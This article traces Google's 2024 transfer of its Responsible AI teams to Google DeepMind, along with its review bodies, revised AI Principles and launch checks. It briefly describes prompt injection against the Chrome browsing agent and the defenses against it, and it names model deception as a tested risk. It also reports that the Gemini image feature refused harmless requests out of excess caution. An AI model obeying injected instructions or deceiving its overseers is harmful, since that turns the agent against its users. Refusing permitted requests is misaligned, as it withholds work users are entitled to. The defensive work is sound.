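# Google's April 2024 transfer of its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind

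## Who handled responsible AI at Google before April 2024

On 18 April 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff that Google was consolidating its AI work, as Bloomberg reported that day in *Google Consolidates Teams With Aim to Create AI Products Faster* (2024). The Google Research teams that built AI models would move into Google DeepMind, the unit behind the Gemini models. So would the Responsible AI teams, which studied and tested AI for harms such as unfair bias. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai also said that Google was standardizing its launch requirements, the conditions an AI feature must meet before release.

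"Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work meant to keep AI systems fair, safe, private and explainable. Google divided this work among a research group in Google Research, a review team on the company's compliance side and a council of senior leaders inside DeepMind. These groups differed in what they could examine and whether they could stop it.

### The 2023 merger

Until the spring of 2023, Google's parent company ran two large AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, was known for the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The Brain team was part of Google Research, the company's computer science research organization, which had developed the transformer, the design underlying today's chatbots. On 20 April 2023 the company merged the two laboratories under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind*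 that the new unit would build "more capable systems more safely and responsibly". Alba and Love (2023) described the merger in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* as an attempt not to fall behind after OpenAI's success with ChatGPT.

The rest of Google Research stayed outside the merger. Jeff Dean, who had run Google's AI and research work, became chief scientist and stopped managing large teams. James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society, took over Google Research. Pichai and Hassabis said it would keep working on a list of subjects, among them privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and "responsible AI". So for the next year, most of the people building Gemini worked under Hassabis, while Google Research's responsible AI researchers worked under Manyika.

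### Marian Croak's group in Google Research

Those researchers belonged to a group called Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. It was led by Marian Croak, an engineer with more than 200 patents, many in internet telephony. She set up the group in February 2021 as a new center of expertise (Hejazi Moghadam, 2021, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*). Most of its people already worked at Google. According to *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021), Google was putting its existing responsible AI teams under one executive to stabilize them during a dispute over the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru.

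The group covered a lot of ground. Meier-Hellstern (2023), in *Responsible AI for Generative Models*, listed foundational machine learning research, human-computer interaction, "sociotechnical research" (the study of a technology together with the people who use it) and AI for social good among its parts. Some of its teams had little to do with testing models in the ordinary sense:

- The Impact Lab studied the effects of AI on human rights and on people's social and economic position, as Smith-Loud (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, explained.
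- The Technology, AI, Society and Culture team worked, among other things, on the people who label training data. Google Research described methods for getting a more diverse set of labelers, and plans to involve outside communities in evaluating models.
- The user experience team carried findings about users to the engineers designing AI products, a gap that Google Research called one of the team's core objectives to bridge.

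Croak's group worked with the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk on a ten-tone skin scale to replace the Fitzpatrick scale, which computer vision developers had long used to sort skin tones. A dermatologist devised the six-point Fitzpatrick scale in 1975 to study sensitivity to ultraviolet light, and it leans toward lighter skin. In a US study by Google researchers, participants found the new scale more inclusive and better at representing their own skin. Google then used it in the Pixel 7 phone, Google Photos and image search, according to its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

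Google's accounts of the Responsible AI group mention no power to hold up a release. Google Research's *Responsible AI* page describes the group's role inside the company as collaborating with and contributing to product teams. Croak told Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, that her group measured how far product teams had adopted its recommended practices, and that "when gaps occur, we fix them". How much influence such a group has over a product depends largely on whether the product's makers want its help.

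### The Responsible Innovation team

The Responsible Innovation team, known inside Google as RESIN, handled formal review. Its roughly 30 people checked projects against the AI Principles, Google's rules for what AI it will build and how. The original principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

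Jen Gennai, who had previously led user research in Google's Trust and Safety team, founded RESIN in 2018. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* traces RESIN's origin to the protests over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that many Google employees opposed. The protests were probably not the only cause, since Gennai told Jana that she had joined the group writing the principles in 2017, before the protests became public.

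In a case Gennai described in the same interview, RESIN assessed a project and Croak's group supplied the tools. Researchers on Google Translate had built a dataset for measuring gender errors in translation and asked for a review. Members of RESIN examined the dataset and recommended publishing a data card, a structured document that explains how a dataset was built and tested. Croak's group had designed the data card format, and one of the format's designers helped write this one. The two groups together had more than 200 people in 2022, and given RESIN's size, most of them must have worked in Croak's group.

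The staff was too small to review everything Google made, so it drew on volunteers, whose number grew from 75 to 423 during 2022. Some parts of the company, such as Google Cloud, ran their own reviews. Elsewhere, Google said, a review began when a team asked for one. Reviewers estimated each risk from the size, likelihood and frequency of the possible harm. They also weighed the harm of *not* launching, for instance when a medical tool might help patients who had no alternative. They then gave "launch guidance", which could be approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. Most projects got approval on condition that the team applied the reviewers' suggestions. LaMDA, an early conversational model, went through eleven reviews.

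Digital Watch reports that most teams did not have to consult RESIN, and that Gennai instead tried to persuade them of the value of coming early. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) suggests a stricter system the following year. It states that the company reviewed "all generative AI projects", and that the number of reviews more than doubled, to over 500. The two accounts can both be true if generative AI was the exception to a voluntary system. Many of the 500 reviews may also have been fairly light, because by then Google had a company-wide process for checking early designs against the law and the principles, and such checks need not have taken much of RESIN's time.

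It is harder to tell whether RESIN could block a release, and two cases point in different directions. In 2022 its reviewers assessed Imagen, a model that generates images from text. Google at first barred the model from generating people, even in internal tests. Employees complained, partly because competitors' models could generate people, and researchers then showed that an existing face classifier could filter out photorealistic faces, so Google loosened the rule. Small internal assessments also found that Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes, and Google did not release the model to the public. This is the best evidence that a review could hold back a release, although Google presented the decision as its own, guided by the reviewers' findings.

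The other case is Bard, the chatbot that Google introduced in March 2023 as its answer to ChatGPT. Employees who tried it beforehand criticized it harshly, and one called it "a pathological liar", according to Bloomberg reporting carried in The Star's *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). 9to5Google, summarizing the same investigation, wrote that Gennai had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard unready for launch. Gennai answered that the decision was not hers alone. She also defended it by saying that Bard was a preview and that the usual review steps did not normally apply to demonstrations. An anonymous former employee rejected that defense in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. If both the report and Gennai's answer are right, she could overrule her own team's evaluators but did not have the final say on the launch.

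In 2022 Google enlarged RESIN and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of global affairs, the organization that also handles lobbying and public policy. In January 2024 Google split RESIN up. Gennai left her post, and about 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, the central team against abuse of Google's services, which was also part of global affairs. Digital Watch reported that employees doubted whether Google would keep to its principles, and that nobody had explained how future reviews would work. Google replied that the work would continue and that the change put responsible AI at the center of its trust and safety efforts.

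The split partly continued changes already under way at Google. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind (2023) had told the British government that Google was incorporating the evaluation of new models into its existing Trust and Safety and risk management procedures. Google's progress update for 2023 also described spreading the work on the principles across different company functions. Google had not announced that its central review team would lose its founder and nearly all its staff in the process.

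### DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

DeepMind had its own Responsibility and Safety Council. By October 2023, the council had been meeting regularly for more than five years, so it began in 2018 or earlier, before the merger, when DeepMind was a separate Alphabet company. Google DeepMind described it as a rotating group of the laboratory's senior leaders from different teams and functions. By March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility.

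A separate staff group, the Responsible Development and Innovation team, did the groundwork for the council. It went through proposed models with the researchers who wanted to build them. Where it saw a possible risk, it worked with them on a written assessment of the model's dangers, benefits and planned safeguards, and updated the assessment as the model developed. The council read the assessment along with the test results. It could then recommend for or against going ahead, or set conditions on safety and ethics.

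That gave the council a wider reach than Croak's group, and it could often act earlier than RESIN because it could review a model before anyone had built a product on it. However, DeepMind says the council made "recommendations", which are weaker than vetoes. Google also had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives, which sat above the individual laboratories and handled issues that were new or especially risky.

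The first Gemini models went through this system. The council reviewed the assessments of the models, while Google's AI Principles reviewers separately assessed products built on them, such as the paid version of the Gemini chatbot. A model could therefore pass the council's review even if a product built on it had problems that only the AI Principles reviewers could catch.

### The Gemini image failure

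At the start of February 2024, Google gave the Gemini app, formerly called Bard, the ability to generate pictures of people. Users soon posted images it had made of America's Founding Fathers as Black, a woman as pope and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. The app also often refused requests for pictures of white people. Conservative commentators accused Google of bias, and within weeks of RESIN's split, Google had stopped the app from generating pictures of people altogether.

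Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the feature ran on the model Imagen 2 and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return a single ethnicity. He said the tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. He also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

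In 2022, reviewers had worried about the opposite fault in the first Imagen, its bias toward lighter skin. In 2023 Google decided to make generated images of people available anyway, subject to strict testing and safeguards. The 2024 feature shows how a safeguard can itself go wrong when nobody catches the cases it does not fit. In *Google CEO on its completely unacceptable AI controversy*, Albergotti (2024) similarly held that the underlying technology was fine and that Google had "messed up on the guardrails". Raghavan's explanation was about tuning, and he did not discuss who had reviewed the feature or what they had found.

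By then the problems extended to the app's written answers, and Alphabet had lost $90 billion in market value in a day. On 27 February Pichai wrote to staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes", stronger evaluations and more red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses). Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) and 9to5Google's *Sundar Pichai addresses Gemini’s ‘unacceptable’ errors and ‘at scale’ fixes* both quote the passage. Trust and Safety, which RESIN had recently joined, did much of the immediate repair work. The Star's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety* (2024) reported that a manager there asked for volunteers to stand by over a weekend for rapid testing, while Google was cutting fewer than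 10 jobs from a group of about 250 in the same organization.

The April reorganization followed seven weeks later. Its structural changes, standard launch requirements and spending on red teaming clearly overlapped with the February promises, and File Hippo's *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024) concluded that Google had "presumably" made the moves to avoid more such embarrassments. That is a journalist's inference, though a reasonable one. Pichai did not mention the image failure in April, and he presented the changes as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. The failure also cannot explain everything he announced or summed up that day, because Google had broken up RESIN before the image feature existed and had been gathering its model builders under Hassabis since the merger a year earlier. The failure most plausibly influenced the launch requirements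 and the extra testing.

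## What Pichai's note moved and what James Manyika kept

Responsible AI took up a fairly short part of Pichai's note of 18 April 2024. The note had sections on models and research, responsible AI, devices, and conduct at work, and he announced staff moves in the first three. He gave no headcount for any move and named none of the Responsible AI teams. Finding out who went to Google DeepMind requires checking staff pages, job titles and the affiliations on researchers' papers.

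These are the moves that affected research or responsibility staff, with the reasons Pichai gave:

| Group | Old home | New home | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams building AI models | Google Research | Google DeepMind | Faster progress and simpler development |
| Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind | To be closer to where Google builds and scales its models |
| "Other responsibility teams", which had already moved | Not stated | Trust and Safety | Google was investing more there in AI testing and evaluation |
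| Computational photography and on-device intelligence teams | Google Research | Platforms & Devices | To bring AI expertise to Google's platforms and devices |

Pichai had two practical aims in moving the model builders. Training a large model ties up thousands of specialized chips, and he wanted this "compute-intensive" work in one place. He also wanted "single access points" for Google's product areas, the company's term for large divisions such as Search and Cloud, so that a product team building on a Google model would have one unit to approach. Until April, both Google Research and Google DeepMind had model builders, so their managers could compete for the same chips and offer product teams overlapping models, though Pichai did not describe either problem. He presented the change as a continuation of earlier ones, including a merger of machine learning infrastructure teams that he credited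 with "smarter compute allocation".

Pichai moved only some of Google Research's teams to Google DeepMind and gave the rest a new mandate. Some coverage made the move sound larger. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Google would consolidate its "models, research and responsible AI teams" under Google DeepMind, which reads as if Google Research had ceased to exist.

Pichai's stated reason for moving the Responsible AI teams was to bring them closer to model development. He wrote that he was changing how they worked "at crucial points in the development cycle". The argument has some merit, because a researcher who finds a fault during training can ask for different data or tuning, while one who first sees the finished model may have to settle for adding a filter. Being nearby also helps a group like Croak's, which had to rely on persuasion.

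Pichai also said that the shifts would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level", but he did not explain who would be accountable for what. Responsibility staff now worked in at least two organizations, Google DeepMind and Trust and Safety, and he did not say how they would divide the work or who would settle disagreements. The "other responsibility teams" almost certainly included RESIN, most of which had joined Trust and Safety in January.

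The device teams moved because Google was combining its hardware unit with the one behind Android and Chrome. Researchers who worked on cameras and on-device AI joined the combined unit, a change that had little to do with responsible AI.

At the end of the note, Pichai said he wanted to preserve Google's "culture of vibrant, open discussion", but he told staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He was addressing the whole company, but the Responsible AI teams studied race, gender and human rights as part of their job, and he did not say where professional criticism ended and disruption began.

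### Google Research's new remit

In April 2023, Pichai and Hassabis listed responsible AI among Google Research's subjects. A year later, Pichai omitted it when he gave Google Research three areas: computing systems, including quantum computing; foundational machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society.

That is what one would expect if the Responsible AI teams had just left, but it is weak evidence that the work stopped. The 2023 list gave examples, introduced by "areas such as", while the 2024 list gives broad headings. Privacy, health and climate are also no longer named, though health and climate fit easily under "applied science and society". Research into how AI affects people could fit there as well. The safest reading is that Google no longer presented responsible AI as one of Google Research's main jobs, but some people there continued the work. Their later publications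 support this.

### Which teams and people moved

Google Research had introduced the teams in Croak's group one by one in a series of blog posts that ended in January 2024. Besides the teams already described, its *RAI-HCT Highlights* covers People + AI Research (PAIR), Perception Fairness, Context in AI Research and AI for Social Good. Clear evidence of where they went exists for only a few of the teams.

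The most useful evidence about individuals comes from two papers with overlapping authors. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, June 2023) released chatbot conversations with safety ratings from people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. Most projects of this kind use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show how far groups disagree about what is safe. All six Google authors listed Google Research as their affiliation.

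Five of the six were co-authors again on Wang, Díaz and colleagues' *Just a strange pic* (July 2025). By then Lora Aroyo and Alicia Parrish were at Google DeepMind, while Ding Wang, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran were still at Google Research.

The second paper was clearly responsible AI work. The researchers asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images for harm and analyzed the 5,372 comments they left. For an image generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man, most of the harm labels raters chose were for violence, because the paint looked like blood. Wang and colleagues concluded that standard safety categories miss much of the reasoning people use to judge harm. Fifteen months after Pichai announced the move, four of the paper's authors were at Google Research and nine were at Google DeepMind.

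SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup* (2024) described a single Responsible AI team moving to DeepMind. Pichai wrote of "Responsible AI teams in Research", which could mean all or some of them. The 2025 affiliations suggest that only some teams moved, unless a number of people went to DeepMind and later came back. The affiliations don't show why any one person changed units, and Aroyo and Parrish may have moved for their own reasons.

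PAIR, which studies how people interact with AI, probably moved at least in part. On her website, the computer scientist Carrie Cai describes herself as both a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a manager in PAIR, so the group seems to have members there. PAIR's former director, Meredith Ringel Morris, also works at Google DeepMind, but this is weaker evidence because she may have left PAIR before April 2024. Stanford HAI's *Meredith Ringel Morris* gives no date for the change.

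The Impact Lab, the group's human rights team, seems to have stayed at Google Research. Google's speaker page for its I/O developer conference a month after the note, *Jamila Smith-Loud*, lists the lab's leader as a research manager for responsible AI at Google Research, but Google could have prepared that listing before the move. The Council on Competitiveness' undated profile, *Dr. Jamila Smith-Loud*, is better evidence because it still places her at Google Research under what looks like a later and more senior title, head of the Impact Lab. If these examples are typical, Google moved people who worked on how models behave and left in place those who studied the wider effects on society. Two teams are too few to be confident of that, and Wang, Díaz and Prabhakaran do not fit the pattern.

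Croak's own unit after the transfer is hard to establish. In January 2023, she signed *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023) as a vice president in Google Research for Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology. TIME's *Marian Croak* (2026) gave her almost the same title in August 2026, but with only "Google" after it. Google's author page for her, *Marian Croak, VP, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology*, does not name a unit either.

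The National Center for Women & Information Technology (NCWIT), a US nonprofit, used Croak's familiar title when it announced an award for her in 2026, but its profile *Marian Rogers Croak* lists her as vice president of "Human Centered AI and Foundational ML". Foundational machine learning is one of the three areas Pichai assigned to Google Research in 2024, but the title is only weak evidence that she stayed in Google Research, because her group had also worked on foundational machine learning before the move. Google Research still had a web page for her group in August 2026, but the newest papers featured on it date from 2022, so Google may have neglected the page.

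Whichever division Croak works in, she is still in contact with the people who build Google's models. She told TIME that she wants people to compare models by user sentiment, cultural intelligence and lasting value as well as by technical benchmarks. According to the magazine, research on those measures already feeds into Google's models.

### What Manyika kept

Manyika lost the model builders, the device researchers and at least some of the Responsible AI researchers, but kept the rest of his division. Pichai wrote that Manyika would continue to oversee Google Research, Technology & Society, and Google Labs, which develops experimental AI products. Yossi Matias would be the "dedicated leader" of Google Research and report to Manyika.

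The career of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a senior Google researcher, gives some idea of how the division changed. Around the time of the note, he led a Google Research team working on language models, smart devices, technology ethics and privacy, according to Aspen Ideas Festival's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*. He is now chief technology officer of Technology & Society. He also founded Paradigms of Intelligence, a group that does fundamental research in areas such as neural computing and artificial life, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Blaise Agüera y Arcas*. People under Manyika therefore still do basic AI research, though Google's main models come from elsewhere.

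Manyika appears to be both a senior vice president at Google and president of its Research, Labs, Technology & Society units. Google's *James Manyika* lists him as senior vice president for those units, while *Commissioner — James Manyika*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), lists him as president. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *James M. Manyika* gives both titles and adds that he reports to the chief executive and also oversees Google's learning and sustainability groups.

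The Academy adds that Manyika "focuses on" the most ambitious innovations of both Google and Google DeepMind, but DeepMind is not among the units he manages. In August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of DeepMind, reporting to Pichai, as Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that roughly 90 responsibility staff were about to leave DeepMind that summer, but Manyika did not gain them.

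Manyika is still one of Google's most visible speakers on the subject. In a Bloomberg interview that Kanchwala (2026) summarized in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*, he said that AI's capabilities should not advance faster than the management of its risks, and that people should take existential risks seriously. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, argued that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of AI agents that can do more together than any single model, and that people will have to learn to govern them. In *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives*, Manyika (2026) wrote that AI should be judged by whom it helps.

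Other executives report on Google's safeguards. Richardson and King (2026) introduced *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google's annual account of how it applies its principles. Laurie Richardson heads Trust and Safety, and Helen King leads responsibility at Google DeepMind. Google moved its responsibility teams to those two organizations in 2024.

### The revised AI Principles

Manyika still helped set the rules those executives apply. On 4 February 2025, ten months after the move, Google replaced the AI Principles it had published in 2018. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Manyika and Hassabis wrote the post explaining the change, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*.

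Google removed its list of applications, including weapons, that it would "not pursue", as quoted by Quartz. Instead, it now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google would judge specific work by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". It would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology. They did not say how much that would count, though custom work for a military would presumably get closer scrutiny than ordinary office software. Google kept the prohibitions in its product policies and terms of use, such as the ban on illegal use.

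Manyika and Hassabis gave three reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and the second was that bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published frameworks that companies could share. The third was a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and they wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". The first two reasons explain why Google might want to update its principles, but they do little to explain why it dropped the ban on weapons. The third explains that much better, since a company that wants to help democracies with their security will find such a ban awkward.

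The revision also weakened the position of Google employees who review projects for harm. Until February 2025, a reviewer who objected to a weapons project could cite a written rule against it. Now the reviewer has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and a senior executive can disagree. Hassabis, who endorsed the new test, led both the unit that built the Gemini models and the Responsible AI researchers who had joined it from Google Research.

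## How Google checks AI models and features before launch

In his April 2024 note, Pichai briefly addressed how Google decides that an AI product is ready. He wrote that Google was "standardizing launch requirements for AI-powered features", though he did not list them, and spending more on red teaming and on broader evaluations of its products' answers. He called this "ongoing work" and presented it as separate from the team transfer, introducing it with the words "beyond these changes".

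Google has since described parts of the procedure in its yearly responsibility reports. Google chose the examples in them, and none is a launch that reviewers stopped.

### The launch requirements

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) gives the fullest description of these checks. Google has one set of requirements for models and another for applications, the products and features built on them. A model's developers must filter the training data for quality, meet safety, privacy and security criteria, and document how they trained the model. The requirements for an application depend on what it does and who will use it. An application that generates video or audio must mark its output as AI-made, for instance with Google's watermark SynthID. One open to minors may need parental supervision features.

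Google published these examples without the full list or any pass marks, so outsiders can't check whether a particular feature met its requirements or whether Google waived any of them.

Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), published a month after Pichai's note, says that some product areas, such as Google Cloud, still had their own launch reviews, so "standardizing" did not mean a single procedure for the whole company. The standard part may be the software that manages launches. Google was still "evolving" that software in February 2025, and a year later the company wrote that application launches went through it systematically.

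Google DeepMind reviews models, and other parts of Google review applications. The split makes sense because the same model can pose different risks in different applications, and some safeguards only work inside an application. The split also means Google has to decide which side should fix a given problem.

### A model: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, is a useful example because Google named most of the steps in the model card. A model card is a short document that describes how a developer built and tested a model and what it is for. Google researchers introduced the idea in 2019.

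The process starts with a written assessment of benefits and harms, which goes to DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. To write it, staff draw on academic literature, outside experts and Google's own ethics research. While developing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology and DNA synthesis. For AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, the assessors also compared the model with existing biology tools and databases. Google mentioned this step in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card but did not include the assessment itself.

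Google runs development evaluations during and after a model's training, and the model's builders use the results to improve it. The 9 May 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* reports that the March model broke Google's text safety rules less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 7 percentage points. The card gives only the difference, so the violation rate could have fallen from 10% to 3% or from 40% to 33%. Specialist red teams also attacked the model by hand, and automated systems did so on a larger scale.

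A group outside the model development team runs what Google calls assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. The group shares general findings with the developers but not its test prompts, because developers could otherwise tune the model to those prompts without making it safer in general. Google reported "low violation rates" from these tests, again without figures. When Google updated the model in May, the only tests it reported repeating were those for child safety.

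Google DeepMind tests for the most severe dangers under its Frontier Safety Framework. It published the first version in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, these covered four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
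- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- deception by the model itself

Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the critical level.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks but did not reach any critical level. The March version solved 21 of 48 challenges in one cybersecurity benchmark, including 4 of the 12 hardest. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. It also had outside testers examine weapons risks, but published only its own results. This left a gap on chemistry, which the outside testers covered but Google's own expert-graded questions did not.

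Google has been inconsistent about whether the council makes the final release decision. In its April 2025 answers to an OECD questionnaire, Google (2025) wrote that the council's decisions "inform releases", and in the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it wrote that the council "informs release decisions". Google wrote that the council "made release decisions" only in the May model card.

By February 2026, Google was naming a different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases" according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The unit that builds the models therefore also approves their release. The *Progress Report* does not say who sits on the forum or how it relates to the council.

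After release, Google monitors user feedback, usage logs and social media for problems and misuse. It has not published how many problems it finds this way.

### A feature: the browsing agent in Chrome

Google checks applications through a different process. One example in the 2026 report is Google's agent in Chrome, which uses Gemini to carry out tasks on websites for a user. One of its main risks is prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions meant to make the agent act against the user.

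In 2025 Google described assessing the risks of applications before launch and giving special testing to those with large or new risks. It discussed this as part of the content safety work that draws on Trust and Safety. An agent that can make purchases would presumably qualify for special testing. Google has since formed a Novel AI Testing team to evaluate advanced agents, but it did not say whether that team tested this agent.

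The 2026 report describes the safeguards in more detail. A second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that do not match what the user wants. Google also restricts the agent to data related to the task, and a classifier checks every page the agent sees for prompt injection. The user has to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. To test the agent, security researchers wrote varied attacks and Google used language models to generate more.

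Google wrote that application launches go through its launch software, central reviews by risk experts and "various application-focused launch review forums". In the 2025 report, it said that executives with expertise in responsible AI study the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. It did not name the forum or the executives who approved the Chrome agent, or report how often the test attacks succeeded. Google's main index of model cards covers only models and has no equivalent cards for such features.

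Google often releases applications in stages. The team behind NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant, tested it first, followed by a wider group in Google Labs. Fifty outside testers kept diaries of their experience, and Google opened a waitlist in the United States before expanding to more than 200 countries and territories. Releasing in stages limits the harm from faults that reviewers miss, if Google acts on early complaints.

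Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* cited a March 2025 Wired article reporting that several product reviewers had quit because they felt Google had not fully addressed their concerns about launches. Google's trust and safety teams added new roles after the complaints.

### The AGI Futures Council and the red teams

The 2026 report also introduces an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety, security and international standards. Google gives it no role in approving individual launches.

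Red teaming is one of the few parts of the process for which Google publishes numbers. In February 2025 it reported that its Content Adversarial Red Team had carried out more than 150 exercises, but did not say over what period. A year later it reported more than 350 in 2025 alone, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. This team is probably the new content-testing group that Google mentioned in May 2024. The increase in exercises fits Pichai's promise to spend more, though Google also had more AI products to test. Google does not define an exercise, and it has not said how many exercises found serious faults or delayed a launch.

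### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google introduced an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 2.5*, 2025). By the end of the month, Google had made it available to all Gemini users (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in March*) but had not published a model card.

Critics said this broke three voluntary commitments, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had done its development and assurance evaluations before release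 and that documentation was "forthcoming". TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google considered the model experimental.

Google published the six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, but acknowledged that it might have a new policy of withholding results until a full release. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller report once per model family.

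Google's later disclosures lend some support to Bankston's first suspicion. The original version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". By 9 May, Google had added those results to the card and explained that tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The framework allows that kind of reasoning from one model to the next. Even so, Google may have released Gemini 2.5 partly because of Gemini 2.0's results, and Gemini 2.5 turned out to reach an alert threshold. Google has not said whether it knew this by 25 March. The spokesperson's quoted statement did not mention the dangerous capability tests.

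The main disagreement was over what counts as a release. Gennai had defended Bard's launch in 2023 partly by calling it a preview, and the "experimental" label served as a similar defense here. That defense is weak for a model that every Gemini user could try, since users face the same risks whatever Google calls the product. The label can also have a lasting effect. Google DeepMind lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro in its *Model cards* index and explains in a footnote that Google released that model only as an experiment.

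Google published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in late June, three months after releasing the model. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's account of biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus a "high" rating and found that DeepSeek had published no such tests for R1.

The dispute continued into August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name outside testers and say when they did their work. Google DeepMind answered that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security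 Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5.

Google did better with its next major model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* dates both the model's release and the card itself to November 2025, and the index dates the card to 18 November. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate report on severe risks published to accompany the launch, describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain". The 2026 progress report names the UK institute and the firms Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside testers. Naming them met part of the lawmakers' third request.

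There is less evidence on whether the cards for later models were published on time. The index dates the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to 19 February 2026 and the Gemini 4 Argon card to 13 October 2026, but it does not give the models' release dates.

### Did the transfer change the checks?

In its published accounts, Google does not attribute any change in these checks to the transfer of the Responsible AI teams. In May 2024 Google repeated Pichai's statement that the moves created clearer accountability, but did not name a test or requirement that had changed as a result.

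Much of the procedure is older than the transfer. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes assurance evaluations for both models and products. Research on social harms also informed the checks by then. Google says its risk assessments before launch drew on a 2023 paper that classified such harms.

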